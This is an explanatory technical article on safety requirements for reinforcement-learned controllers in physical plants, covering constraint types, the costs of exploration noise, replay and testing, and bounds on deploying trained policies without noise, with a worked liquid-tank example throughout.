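# Safety requirements for learned control policies in physical plants

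## How a learned controller fits into a plant

A learned control policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands for valves, motors or magnetic coils, and is found by training rather than written by an engineer. The plant is the physical system that receives the commands, such as a distillation column, an engine or a robot. Most such policies come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, scores the results and shifts towards the actions that scored well. This trial and error needs some randomness, but plant operators want a controller whose behaviour they can repeat, trace and check. Much of the subject concerns ways to provide such a controller.

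Learned controllers are still unusual in production, though one operates a butadiene distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying trained controllers, observes that reinforcement learning does well in simulated industrial processes but rarely reaches production where safety is critical. It attributes this to a lack of sound criteria for deployment rather than to weak algorithms. Such criteria have to start from what a controller does and what already surrounds it in the plant.

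### The control loop

A sensor measures some property of the plant, such as a temperature or a level. The controller compares the reading with a target, the set-point, and computes a command. An actuator, typically a valve or a motor, carries out the command. The plant responds, the sensor registers the response, and the cycle starts again. Anything else that affects the plant is a disturbance, such as a change in the feed, a cold night or a fouled pipe. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes disturbances in the definition because they produce the new readings that the controller must respond to. The controller can correct a deviation without information about its cause. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in robots and points out that the world keeps changing while the computer is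 still computing its next command.

A tank of liquid will serve as an example throughout. Let h be the deviation of the level from its set-point, in percentage points, and let k count minutes. Then

h(k+1) = 0.95 h(k) + u(k) + d(k)

The factor 0.95 reflects a tank that corrects itself slightly, because a fuller tank drains faster. The term u is the change the controller makes through the inlet valve during the minute, and d is the disturbance. The level must stay between +5 and −5. The policy is

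u(k) = −0.15 h(k)

so that a level 4 points too high leads the controller to take out 0.6 points. Substituting the policy into the tank equation gives

h(k+1) = 0.95 h(k) − 0.15 h(k) + d(k) = 0.8 h(k) + d(k)

With no disturbance, the deviation is multiplied by 0.8 each minute. A deviation of 4 points falls to 3.2, then 2.56, then 2.05, so about half of it is gone in three minutes. Without the controller, the tank would need nearly fourteen minutes to halve the deviation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for linear plants, where a matrix A + BK takes the place of 0.8 and the loop is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues have magnitudes below one. For this tank, A is 0.95, B is 1 and K is −0.15, which gives 0.8.

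A persistent disturbance is harder for this policy to correct. If the feed adds an extra half point every minute, the level settles 2.5 points high, because 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. Without the controller, it would settle 10 points high, well past the limit.

### Learning a policy by trial and error

Reinforcement learning has its own words for the same loop. The state is the information that describes the plant at a given moment (here h), the action is the command (here u), and the policy is the controller. After each step the learner receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later ones discounted:

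return = r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, "expected" because disturbances make every run different. Process engineers often reverse the sign and minimise a cost, as Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, do.

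Suppose the reward for the tank is −h², the level starts 4 points high, and there is neither disturbance nor discounting. Doing nothing gives a return of about −164, and the policy u = −0.15 h gives about −44. A much more aggressive policy, u = −0.95 h, removes the whole deviation in one minute and gives −16, which is the best possible return because the starting deviation alone contributes −16. However, this policy would move the valve sharply in response to every small fluctuation in a noisy sensor. To discourage this, an engineer has to include a penalty for valve movement in the reward, because training optimizes only the reward.

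The policy is usually a neural network. Developers train it by running it, recording states, actions and rewards, and adjusting the network's parameters, many thousands of times. Methods that work without a model of the plant require very little prior knowledge, but Schoellig and colleagues say they need extremely large amounts of data and provide no safety guarantee of their own. Developers therefore commonly train the policy in a simulator, where an overflowing tank does no harm, and then move it to the hardware. They often vary the simulator's settings during training so that the policy does not depend on a single, possibly wrong, version of the plant. Some developers train on recorded plant data instead, but the policy may then end up in situations the records hardly cover.

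A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state. The tank policy is deterministic, so a level 4 points high always produces −0.6. A stochastic policy draws its action from a probability distribution. If a random number with a standard deviation of 0.2 were added to the tank policy's output, the same reading might produce −0.45 one time and −0.83 another. During training, such exploration noise lets the learner find better actions than its current policy would give. A deterministic policy makes the command for a given state repeatable, but it does not make the plant predictable, because the disturbance d and the level still vary from minute to minute.

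### The layers around the controller

Any sizeable plant relies on more than one controller. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes the usual layers of control and protection in a continuous chemical plant, from the bottom up: many small control loops, coordinating controllers, alarms and human operators, and an automatic shutdown.

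The small loops mostly use PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control, which acts on the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The tank policy uses only the proportional part, with a gain of 0.15. Its lasting 2.5-point offset under a steady disturbance is a familiar defect of proportional control, which the integral part is meant to remove.

Model predictive control (MPC) often sits above the small loops. At every step, an MPC controller uses a model of the plant to optimise a short sequence of future actions subject to explicit limits (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Learning in Robotics*). It carries out only the first action and then solves the problem again from the new state. In a refinery or chemical works, the loops generally run on a distributed control system, a network of local controllers under a supervisory level that sends them set-points and collects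 their data. Operators watch the process on its displays and can change set-points or take over by hand.

An alarm alerts an operator when a reading leaves its normal range, but this protection is limited because the operator may not respond correctly. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. It allows a failure rate of one in a hundred only where the owner has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a site relies on to prevent a major accident needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary one.

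Fixed protective functions are the next layer after the operator. HSE distinguishes trips, which detect that the plant has passed a set point and bring it to a safe state, from interlocks, which block a control action that could start a hazard. In everyday usage, "interlock" commonly covers any fixed function, independent of the controller, that stops or isolates equipment at a set limit. The most critical of these functions belong to a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) explains that this separation is meant to keep the safety system working if the ordinary control system fails. Some modern designs let the two systems communicate, but the safety system must still meet its own standard, which grades reliability in safety integrity levels.

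A learned policy can make a plant less safe by making the safety system act too often, even if the safety system itself is unchanged. For a control system that wasn't designed as a safety system, HSE accepts no claim better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years. If an operator catches nine of every ten such failures, and the operator's failures are independent of the control system's, the safety system has to act about once in 114 years. If a learned policy drives the plant towards its limits once a month, the safety system has to act 1.2 times a year with the same operator. This exceeds HSE's limit for low-demand operation, which is one demand a year.

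### Where the policy sits

A learned policy is usually part of the ordinary control system and does not alter the protective layers. It has two natural places in that system, and *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025) builds both. In the direct version, the policy outputs the control actions. In the hierarchical version, it chooses set-points, and an MPC controller below it works out the actions to reach them. A policy in the direct position can still use PID. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes a two-tank system, similar to the example above, in which the learned part of the controller has the form of a PID rule and a program on a PC adjusts its settings.

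Placing the policy above a trusted controller is mostly safer, because the controller stands between the policy and the valves. Alhazmi tested a strict form of this arrangement on a simulated chemical plant, using a language model as the supervisor instead of a policy trained for the task. The model could move nine set-points, switch on prepared control loops, start approved procedures or order a shutdown, but it could not command a valve. Interlocks halted the plant at a reactor pressure of 3,000 kilopascals or a temperature of 175 °C, whatever the model proposed. The arrangement stabilised almost every disturbance that had shut the plant down under the basic loops alone. A policy can still do harm through set-points, although they give it less control than valves would. In the test, sequences of set-point changes sometimes destabilised the liquid held in one vessel, even though a simulation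 had screened each proposal beforehand.

In either place, the policy needs something to hand control to. A simpler, trusted controller that fills this role is called a backup controller. *DEPLOY-RL* falls back on PID or MPC when a trained controller fails its certification.

### Three strengths of limit

"The level must stay between +5 and −5" can mean several things, and much disagreement about whether a learned policy is safe arises because people interpret such requirements differently. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. Let c(k) be the amount by which the plant exceeds its limit at step k, so the limit holds when c(k) ≤ 0. For the tank, c(k) = |h(k)| − 5.

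The strongest is a hard constraint, which allows no exceptions:

c(k) ≤ 0 for every k

A probabilistic constraint asks for the same thing with a stated probability p:

Pr[ c(k) ≤ 0 ] ≥ p for every k

The weakest of the three limits only an expected total over a run of N steps, with some budget B:

E[ c(0) + c(1) + … + c(N−1) ] ≤ B

The middle one is weaker than it sounds. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a tank that left its limits for one minute every day, at a random time, would still satisfy a probability of 99.9% for each minute. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter form, in which the whole run must stay inside the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is nearly always more useful for a plant.

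The expected total can stay within budget even when the level goes well past its limit. Suppose the cost is the number of minutes the tank spends outside its limits, and the budget is an average of 0.1 minutes a day. The level stays within limits on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day a surge from an upstream unit adds 8 points in one minute, while the level is at its set-point. The level then reads 8, 6.4, 5.12 and 4.1 in successive minutes, so it spends three minutes above the +5 limit. The expected cost is 3/100, or 0.03 minutes a day, which is less than a third of the budget. The policy therefore meets the third requirement, although the level has gone 3 points over its limit. If the rim of the tank is at +5, liquid has spilled.

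Counting minutes at least avoids the cruder error of summing |h| − 5 over all minutes. In that sum, every minute inside the limits contributes a negative number, so a minute at the set-point cancels out a minute at +10.

Much research uses the expected form of constraint, largely because it suits algorithms that learn by averaging over samples. Bloor and colleagues also give this reason, but they consider the form insufficient for most engineering systems and write that process plants typically need limits that hold at every step, both during and after training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that such limits are much harder to learn, since the policy must respect them under every random outcome. Designers therefore often enforce them with a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and changes it if it could lead to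 a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, and accepts softer ones for preferences and for small overshoots from which the system can recover.

A hard constraint also has no definite meaning until someone specifies the disturbances under which it must hold. If d never exceeds 1 point in either direction, the tank policy will always keep a level that starts within the limits inside them, because the worst case is 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. Schoellig and colleagues call a set with this property forward invariant, and stress that satisfying a limit now is not the same as being safe. If d can reach 1.5, a tank at 4.9 is still within its limits but may be at 5.42 a minute later. No policy, learned or otherwise, could have kept the level below 5 during the surge of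 8 points, because the surge arrives after the controller has chosen its action for that minute. The remedy has to come from outside the policy: a larger tank, a restriction in the feed line, or an interlock that closes the feed before the surge reaches the tank.

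## What random actions cost in a plant, and when they are needed

*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) says that stochastic controllers are often undesirable because they lack robustness, safety and traceability, and it names industrial plants among the places where this matters. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) makes the same claim with "reliability" in place of robustness. Both papers use the claim as a premise for work on training methods. Whether it holds depends on the size of the noise, what the plant's log records and the kind of limit the plant must respect.

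### Limits and margins

Take the tank policy u = −0.15 h and add a random number e(k) to its command each minute, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With no outside disturbance, the level follows

h(k+1) = 0.8 h(k) + e(k)

Each minute, the loop keeps 0.8² = 0.64 of the level's variance, and the noise adds 1. The variance V settles where V = 0.64 V + 1, so V = 1/0.36. The standard deviation of the level is 1/0.6, or 1.67 points, so the limits at +5 and −5 lie three standard deviations from the set-point. A Gaussian variable falls outside such limits about 0.27% of the time, or about 4 minutes a day. Without the noise, the level would stay at the set-point.

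The time the level spends outside its limits depends strongly on the size of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limits are six standard deviations away, and the level spends about one minute outside them in a thousand years. But no Gaussian noise satisfies a hard constraint, because a Gaussian draw has no upper bound.

The usual fix is to truncate the noise by discarding any draw larger than some bound b. This restores the hard guarantee, but the noise takes up part of the margin meant for disturbances. If D is the largest disturbance, the worst case for a tank that starts at its limit of 5 is 0.8 × 5 + b + D, which stays within the limit only if b + D is at most 1. With noise truncated at 0.4, the policy tolerates disturbances of only 0.6 points instead of 1.

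A policy's own noise adds to whatever noise the plant already has, which weakens the reply that plants are noisy anyway. Sensors and actuators are never exact, and a good policy has to cope with that. For example, *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* (2020) reports that a simulated walking robot's policy tolerated Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on its actions. The table gives the result for the tank, with independent Gaussian disturbances. Valve movement is the average change in the command from one minute to the next.

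| Action noise (standard deviation) | Disturbance (standard deviation) | Level (standard deviation) | Minutes a day outside the limits | Valve movement per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 3.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.70 | 4.7 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.36 | 49 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.9 | 1.22 |

If the noise is small compared with the disturbances, the level hardly changes. If the two are equal, the time outside the limits grows more than twelvefold. So the reply works for the level when the noise is small, but less well for the valve, which moves twice as much even in the second row.

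### Wear on valves, motors and tendons

The first and last rows show why wear should be considered separately. A disturbance and an equally large action noise have the same effect on the level, but the action noise moves the valve almost ten times as much. This is because the policy passes on only 15% of a deviation in the level to the valve, while its own noise reaches the valve in full. An operator who watches only the level would not see the extra valve movement.

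Robots show the same pattern. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) point out that a real machine smooths out rapid changes in its commands. The motors still have to carry out those changes. The team trained a policy on a humanoid robot's neck, which is driven by four tendons, and added fresh noise at each of 30 steps a second. They had to stop early because the noise was damaging the tendons through friction on their bearings and would have broken them. Exploration noise during training may be larger than an operator would accept in production, but this is direct evidence that it damaged hardware before one planned experiment was complete.

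Noise can do more harm when the policy sends set-points to a faster controller below it. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) offers an explanation from robot arms, where a jump in the commanded position immediately becomes a position error that the inner controller multiplies by its gain. In a plant, a PID loop with a proportional gain of 5 would turn a one-point jump in the set-point into a five-point jump in the valve command.

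Smoother noise makes commands less jerky but can let the plant drift further. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove a simulated robot arm with nothing but noise, in runs of 50 steps. With independent draws, the gripper's furthest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm. With "red" noise, which changes slowly from step to step, the commands were 19 times less jerky, but the average distance rose to 61.4 cm. Straying further is useful in training, where the aim is to try new things, but not in a tank with limits. Suppose the tank's noise keeps its standard deviation of 1 but carries over nine-tenths of its value from each minute to the next. The valve then moves less than a third as much as with independent draws, but the level has time to follow the noise and spends more than five hours a day outside its limits.

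Commands can still swing back and forth after the noise is removed. The deterministic policy u = −1.9 h multiplies the tank's deviation by −0.95 each minute, so a level 4 points high is 3.8 points low a minute later, then 3.61 high, and so on for most of an hour. Training can produce such policies. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) compares four training methods on four simulated tasks, using a score that rises with the amount of rapid fluctuation in the commands. On a pendulum, the two methods that learn deterministic policies scored 47.6 and 43.9, while the two that learn stochastic policies each scored about 9.3. The ranking was the same on a simulated moon lander, but not on the other two tasks. Mysore and colleagues suspect that randomness during training lets a policy explore more widely and so settle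 on gentler behaviour.

Oscillating commands can also increase current draw and damage hardware. In Mysore and colleagues' test flights, a small drone drew 22.87 amperes under an existing learned controller and 8.07 under a tuned PID controller. Retraining the learned controller with a penalty on abrupt commands reduced the draw to 4.86 amperes, although the drone followed the pilot's commands less accurately. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) warns that such rapid motor signals can lead to overheating and mechanical failure. Even policies without action noise can differ widely in how smoothly they move. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) ran two deterministic learned policies on a real robot arm, 20 times each, and one moved with 47% less jerk than the other. A plant owner who cares about wear therefore has to measure how much the actuators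 move, whether the policy is random or deterministic.

### Replaying an incident and repeating a test

After an incident, investigators want to reproduce the controller's commands by feeding the recorded readings back into it. This works with a deterministic policy, but a stochastic one gives different commands each time unless the log also contains the random draws.

The remedy is cheap. *Retriever* (2026), which describes a software framework for robots, treats a stochastic policy as a deterministic function with one more input:

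a(k) = f(z(k), ε(k))

Here z(k) is what the policy observes and ε(k) is the random draw. The framework records either the draws or the seed, the number that starts a pseudorandom generator and determines its sequence. Exact replay also requires arithmetic that gives identical results every time. Ordinary neural-network software does not always provide this, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order. Even a deterministic policy may therefore not replay to the last digit unless engineers choose software with repeatable arithmetic.

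If the noise is simple, investigators may not need the seed to work out what was drawn. Suppose the tank's log shows a level of 4.6 and a command of +0.81, after which the level rose to 5.18. The policy without noise would have commanded −0.69, so the draw must have been +1.5. The controller opened the inlet when the tank was nearly full, and the only explanation is that it drew a large number. There is no faulty sensor or badly tuned gain to correct, only the noise itself. To an operator watching at the time, an inlet opening at a level of 4.6 would have looked exactly like a fault. Logging lets investigators replay the event, but it doesn't make the controller any easier to follow while it runs.

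Random actions also make testing harder. If the starting level and the disturbances are fixed, a deterministic policy always gives the same result, so one run is enough. A stochastic policy's results vary, so an engineer has to repeat the same scenario many times. The noisy tank, at 4 minutes a day outside its limits, would get through at least 84% of one-hour tests without a violation. Repairs are also harder to confirm. If a deterministic policy fails a scenario and passes it after a change, the change made the difference, but a stochastic policy may have passed by chance.

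*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) reports that taking the best of several sampled attempts, instead of the average attempt, raised a robot policy's success rate from 31% to 48%. The policy could often do the task but did not reliably sample the right actions on a single try. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) proposes measuring reproducibility alongside average return, and notes that a policy can have poor reproducibility and still satisfy its safety constraints. A plant might reject a policy either for poor reproducibility or for violating safety constraints.

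### Sampled and mean actions compared

Many stochastic policies output the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution and then draw an action from it. An operator can send the mean to the plant instead, but this may reduce performance.

In *Smart Magnetic Microrobots Learn to Swim with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Behrens and Ruder (2022) compared sampled and mean actions on a physical robot. The robot was a soft magnetic spiral 4.4 mm long, which swam round a water-filled circular channel while the policy set the currents in electromagnets beneath it. They trained three policies with soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for completing the task while acting as randomly as possible, and ran each for 3,000 steps with sampled actions and with mean actions. The mean actions moved the robot faster in all three cases, so a policy trained to act randomly does not necessarily need that randomness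 after training. The experiment used only one robot and one channel, and it measured speed rather than violated limits.

Simulated results for flow policies, a different family, support the same conclusion. A flow policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small computed steps. One argument for this design is that a task may have several good solutions. *MARS Policy* (2026) gives the example of a navigation task, where the random starting point lets the policy represent several valid paths. Averaging those paths would be dangerous, since the average of passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right is a collision. But an operator can also fix the starting noise, usually at zero, and the policy will then follow one path.

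*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compares random starting noise, zero noise and the average of 64 sampled actions on three simulated manipulation tasks, using policies trained on demonstrations. In the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, the success rates were 80% with random noise, 78% with zero noise and 76% with averaging. In the other two, random and zero noise tied, and averaging lowered the success rate by two points. Even in situations chosen to have several good actions, the sampled actions formed a single cluster. In these tasks, the randomness contributed almost nothing after training. The training methods themselves come with theorems on when it is safe to switch the noise off.

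### Budgets that reward a coin toss

In some problems, a random policy is better than any simple deterministic one. The best-known examples come from constrained Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep each expected cost within its limit. A limit on expected cost is the weakest of the three kinds of limit.

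A hypothetical furnace has a boost mode. Each minute of boosting produces one extra unit of product and one unit of pollutant, and normal running produces neither. The permit allows an average of 0.5 units of pollutant a minute. The furnace is always in the same state, so a stationary policy, one whose rule doesn't change over time, is defined by a single number p, the probability of boosting in any given minute. Its average reward is p extra units of product a minute, and its average pollution is p units a minute. The best choice within the permit is p = 0.5, which means boosting at random in half of the minutes on average, for an average reward of 0.5. A deterministic stationary policy has to use either p = 1, which breaks the permit, or p = 0, which yields no extra product.

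The coin has no advantage on average over a controller that remembers its last action. Such a controller can deterministically boost every other minute, which also earns 0.5 at a cost of 0.5. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) gives a general result which implies that memory cannot do better than this. For every policy that uses the full history, there is a randomized policy using only the current state that earns at least as much within the same budgets.

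Alternation is more regular than the coin. Suppose the permit also caps emissions at 30 units in any hour. Alternation emits exactly 30 every hour, whereas the coin exceeds 30 in about 45% of hours. In a typical day, the coin will also produce a run of about ten minutes of boosting, which could matter if boosting heats the furnace. Alternation is clearly the better policy for a plant, although the two are equally good solutions to the mathematical problem as posed.

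Even where random actions help, a policy rarely needs them in many states. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a result for problems with a fixed starting state, a single constraint, and the same discount rate for reward and cost. In these problems, some optimal stationary policy chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state and takes a fixed action in every other state.

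Many physical plants do not need random actions at all. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) proves that in atomless discounted problems with bounded rewards, every policy has a deterministic stationary counterpart with the same expected reward and costs. Atomless means that no single state ever has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. A level subject to continuous disturbances satisfies this, because the probability that it takes any exact value, such as 1.3, is zero.

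Suppose the furnace controller also reads the outside temperature, which is above its median half the time and has no effect on the product or the pollutant. "Boost when it is warmer than the median" is a deterministic rule that boosts half the time, just like the coin. The randomness comes from the weather, and anyone with the temperature record can check every decision. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, consider the atomless assumption mild because random perturbations are common in physical systems. The assumption can fail where the state includes switches, batch counters or valves with a few fixed positions. An engineer can then give the controller memory, as with the alternating furnace.

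A controller has no reason to randomize under a hard constraint. If the furnace may never emit more than 0.5 units in any minute, boosting is forbidden, and a controller that tosses a coin to decide whether to boost breaks the limit in half of all minutes. More generally, if a policy chooses at random between two actions and the limit must always hold, both actions must be safe, because either might be chosen. The expected return of the random choice is an average of the two actions' expected returns, so always taking the better action earns at least as much and is just as safe. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves by a similar argument that a deterministic optimal policy exists when the constraint must hold after every history the plant can reach, though the policy may need to remember that history.

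*Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) shows that stationary deterministic policies are also optimal when the constraint limits the resources a policy may use, and so the actions it can take. Random actions therefore matter mainly when the constraint is on expected cost.

### States that look alike

Randomness can also help when the sensors don't show the whole state. Suppose a pump has stopped delivering and the only reading is zero flow. Either the filter in front of the pump is blocked, which a backflush will clear, or gas has collected in the pump, which venting will clear. The wrong remedy changes nothing. A deterministic policy that uses only the current reading has to choose the same remedy every time, so in one of the two cases it will repeat the wrong remedy forever.

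A policy that chooses between backflushing and venting at random, with equal probability, will eventually find the right remedy. It needs two attempts on average, but has about one chance in a thousand of still being stuck after ten. A policy that remembers its last attempt does better, because it can backflush first, vent if that fails, and never need more than two attempts. A pressure gauge between the filter and the pump would be better still. The pressure there falls if the filter is blocked, so the policy could choose correctly the first time. Random choice helps when the policy lacks information, but a plant can usually be set up to provide that information.

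Behrens and Ruder used this approach with their swimming robot. A single camera frame shows where the robot is but not how fast it is moving, so states that differ only in speed look identical. They gave the policy three observations taken 0.3 seconds apart, from which it could infer the speed. Where a few past readings are not enough, engineers use a state estimator, a program that combines the readings with a model of the plant to estimate what the sensors do not measure. A deterministic policy can then act on the estimate in place of the missing state.

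Both remedies have drawbacks. With memory, the log must contain more, because the same reading can produce different commands depending on what came before. An investigator needs the recent readings or the estimator's internal values, just as they would need the random draws for a stochastic policy. Unlike the draws, these values describe the plant, so they can explain a command as well as reproduce it.

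### Opponents who exploit predictability

An opponent's actions may depend on what the controller is about to do, unlike disturbances such as weather and changes in feed. Suppose an intruder in a plant's network can falsify one of two sensors each minute, and the controller has time to check only one of them against an independent measurement. If the controller checks them in a fixed order and the intruder knows it, the intruder can always falsify the other sensor and never be caught. If the controller chooses at random, each falsified reading has an even chance of being discovered, and after five minutes the intruder has about a 3% chance of remaining undetected. Giving the controller memory so it can follow a more complicated schedule doesn't help, because the intruder can learn that schedule too.

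Control engineers also use random commands to detect tampering, a technique called physical watermarking. An intruder may replay old sensor recordings to hide what is happening in the plant. If the controller adds a small random signal to its commands, genuine readings will respond to it and recorded ones will not. The signal causes some of the extra movement shown in the table above, so it must be small enough for the valve to tolerate and for the plant to stay within its limits.

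In both cases the commands or checks only have to be unpredictable to the intruder. A pseudorandom generator with a secret seed provides that, and the plant's owner, who holds the seed, can replay every decision afterwards. The learned policy itself can also stay deterministic, with one separate component adding the watermark to its command within a fixed bound and another choosing which sensor to check.

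## Training with noise and deploying without it

The simplest way to get a deterministic policy is to train with exploration noise and set the noise to zero before the policy controls the plant. This practice, called deterministic deployment, was common before much theory supported it. Earlier convergence results concerned the best noisy policy, not the noiseless one that operators run. Montenegro and colleagues (2024) worked out how much performance can drop when the noise is removed and how much training it takes to keep that drop small.

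The policy used in training is a deterministic policy with adjustable parameters θ, plus white noise ε. The noise has a mean of zero and a mean squared length of at most dσ², where d is the number of components in ε and σ sets its size. The draws must be independent of one another and of the state of the plant. Setting ε to zero leaves the original deterministic policy.

### Two places to add the noise

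The tank policy is u = −K h, with a single parameter, the gain K, which has been 0.15 so far. Action-based exploration adds a fresh draw to every command:

u(k) = −K h(k) + ε(k)

Parameter-based exploration makes one draw at the start of a run and keeps the altered gain until the run ends:

u(k) = −(K + ε) h(k)

GPOMDP is a standard training method for action noise. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the noisy policy N times and record the levels, commands and rewards.
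2. Compute a score for every command, which is the rate at which the log-probability of that command changes with K. For Gaussian noise, the score is −ε h/σ².
3. Multiply each reward by the sum of the scores up to that minute, because later commands cannot have affected it. Add up the results over each run, with any discounting, and average over the N runs. This estimates the slope of the expected return with respect to K.
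4. Move K a small step up the slope.

Suppose the level starts 4 points high, the reward is −h², σ is 0.2, and each run covers only two readings. In one run the first draw is −0.2, so the level falls to 3.0 and the second reward is −9. In another the draw is +0.2, the level falls only to 3.4, and the second reward is −11.56. The scores are +20 and −20. The first reward is −16 in both runs, so it cancels. The second draw comes too late to affect either reward and contributes nothing on average. The estimated slope is

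(20 × −9 + (−20) × −11.56) / 2 = 25.6

The slope is positive, so a higher gain is better, and a step size of 0.001 moves K from 0.15 to about 0.176.

PGPE (parameter-exploring policy gradients) is the equivalent for parameter noise:

1. Draw N gains around the current K.
2. Run the plant once with each gain, without any further noise.
3. Multiply the return of each run by the score of its gain, ε/σ², and average the results.
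4. Move K a small step up the slope.

With σ at 0.05, draws of +0.05 and −0.05 give gains of 0.20 and 0.10. The levels after a minute are again 3.0 and 3.4, and the returns are −25 and −27.56. The scores are +20 and −20, and the slope is again 25.6.

The two methods strain a plant differently. PGPE does not make the valve jitter, because the policy is deterministic within each run, but a badly drawn gain stays in use for the whole run. The tank runs away from its set-point if the gain is below −0.05. If gains are drawn with a mean of 0.15 and a σ of 0.2, about 16% of runs would use such a gain.

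### What switching off the noise can cost

Let J_D(θ) be the expected return of the deterministic policy, and J_N(θ) the expected return with the same parameters and the noise on. The main assumption is that J_D is Lipschitz, which means that shifting the policy by a distance x changes the return by at most L times x. For parameter noise, x is the distance between two sets of parameters. For action noise, it is the distance between commands, and L adds up the effects of changing them at every step. Montenegro and colleagues prove that, for every θ,

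|J_D(θ) − J_N(θ)| ≤ L √d σ

Here d is the number of parameters for PGPE and the number of action dimensions for GPOMDP. In words, the noisy and noise-free returns differ by at most the sensitivity of the return times the typical length of the noise.

Training finds the parameters θ_N that are best with the noise on, and these may not be the best without it. If J_D* is the return of the best deterministic policy, then

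J_D* − J_D(θ_N) ≤ 2 L √d σ

The factor of two comes from bounding the effect of noise twice. Adding noise to the best deterministic policy worsens its performance by at most L√d σ. With noise, θ_N does at least as well as that policy, because training selected θ_N for its performance under noise. Removing the noise from θ_N then worsens performance by at most another L√d σ.

The paper also constructs a problem in which the loss is at least 0.28 L√d σ, so a better proof could improve the constant but not the dependence on L, d and σ. With L = 2, d = 4 and σ = 0.1, the two returns differ by at most 0.4, the deployed policy loses at most 0.8, and the loss is at least 0.112 in some problems.

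In practice L can be far larger. For action noise, the paper derives

L = L_p R / (1 − γ)² + L_r / (1 − γ)

where R is the largest possible reward, and L_p and L_r measure how strongly the (log) probabilities of the next state and the reward respond to the action. With γ = 0.99 and the other three quantities equal to 1, L is 10,100. For one action and σ = 0.1, the noisy and noise-free returns could then differ by up to 1,010, although every return in this problem lies between −100 and 100. A bound like that certifies nothing about a particular plant. It is usually better to run both versions of the policy in a simulator and measure the difference.

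### When the best policy stays the same

In some problems the noise lowers the return during training but does not change which policy is best. The tank is one, if the reward is quadratic. Let the cost each minute be h² + ρu², where ρ sets the penalty on valve movement, and write a = 0.95 − K. With action noise of standard deviation σ and disturbances of standard deviation D, the level follows

h(k+1) = a h(k) + ε(k) + d(k)

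The noise has a mean of zero and is independent of the level, so the cross terms vanish when both sides are squared and averaged:

E[h(k+1)²] = a² E[h(k)²] + σ² + D²

Summing the discounted costs from a starting level h(0) gives

cost(K) = (1 + ρK²) / (1 − γa²) × [ h(0)² + γ(σ² + D²)/(1 − γ) ] + ρσ²/(1 − γ)

The noise appears only in the square bracket and in the last term, and neither contains K. The best gain therefore minimises the first fraction, whatever the value of σ, so an engineer who trained with the noise and then removed it would lose nothing. With ρ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the best gain is 0.57. When the plant starts 4 points high and has no disturbances, the cost with this gain is 24.7 without noise and 34.9 with σ at 0.2.

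Parameter noise does not have this property, because it multiplies the level. If each run in the same example raises or lowers the gain by 0.3 with equal probability, the best centre moves from 0.57 to 0.66. Training shifts the centre upwards because a gain that is too low raises the cost more than one that is too high. Deploying 0.66 instead of 0.57 increases the cost only slightly here, from 24.7 to 25.1.

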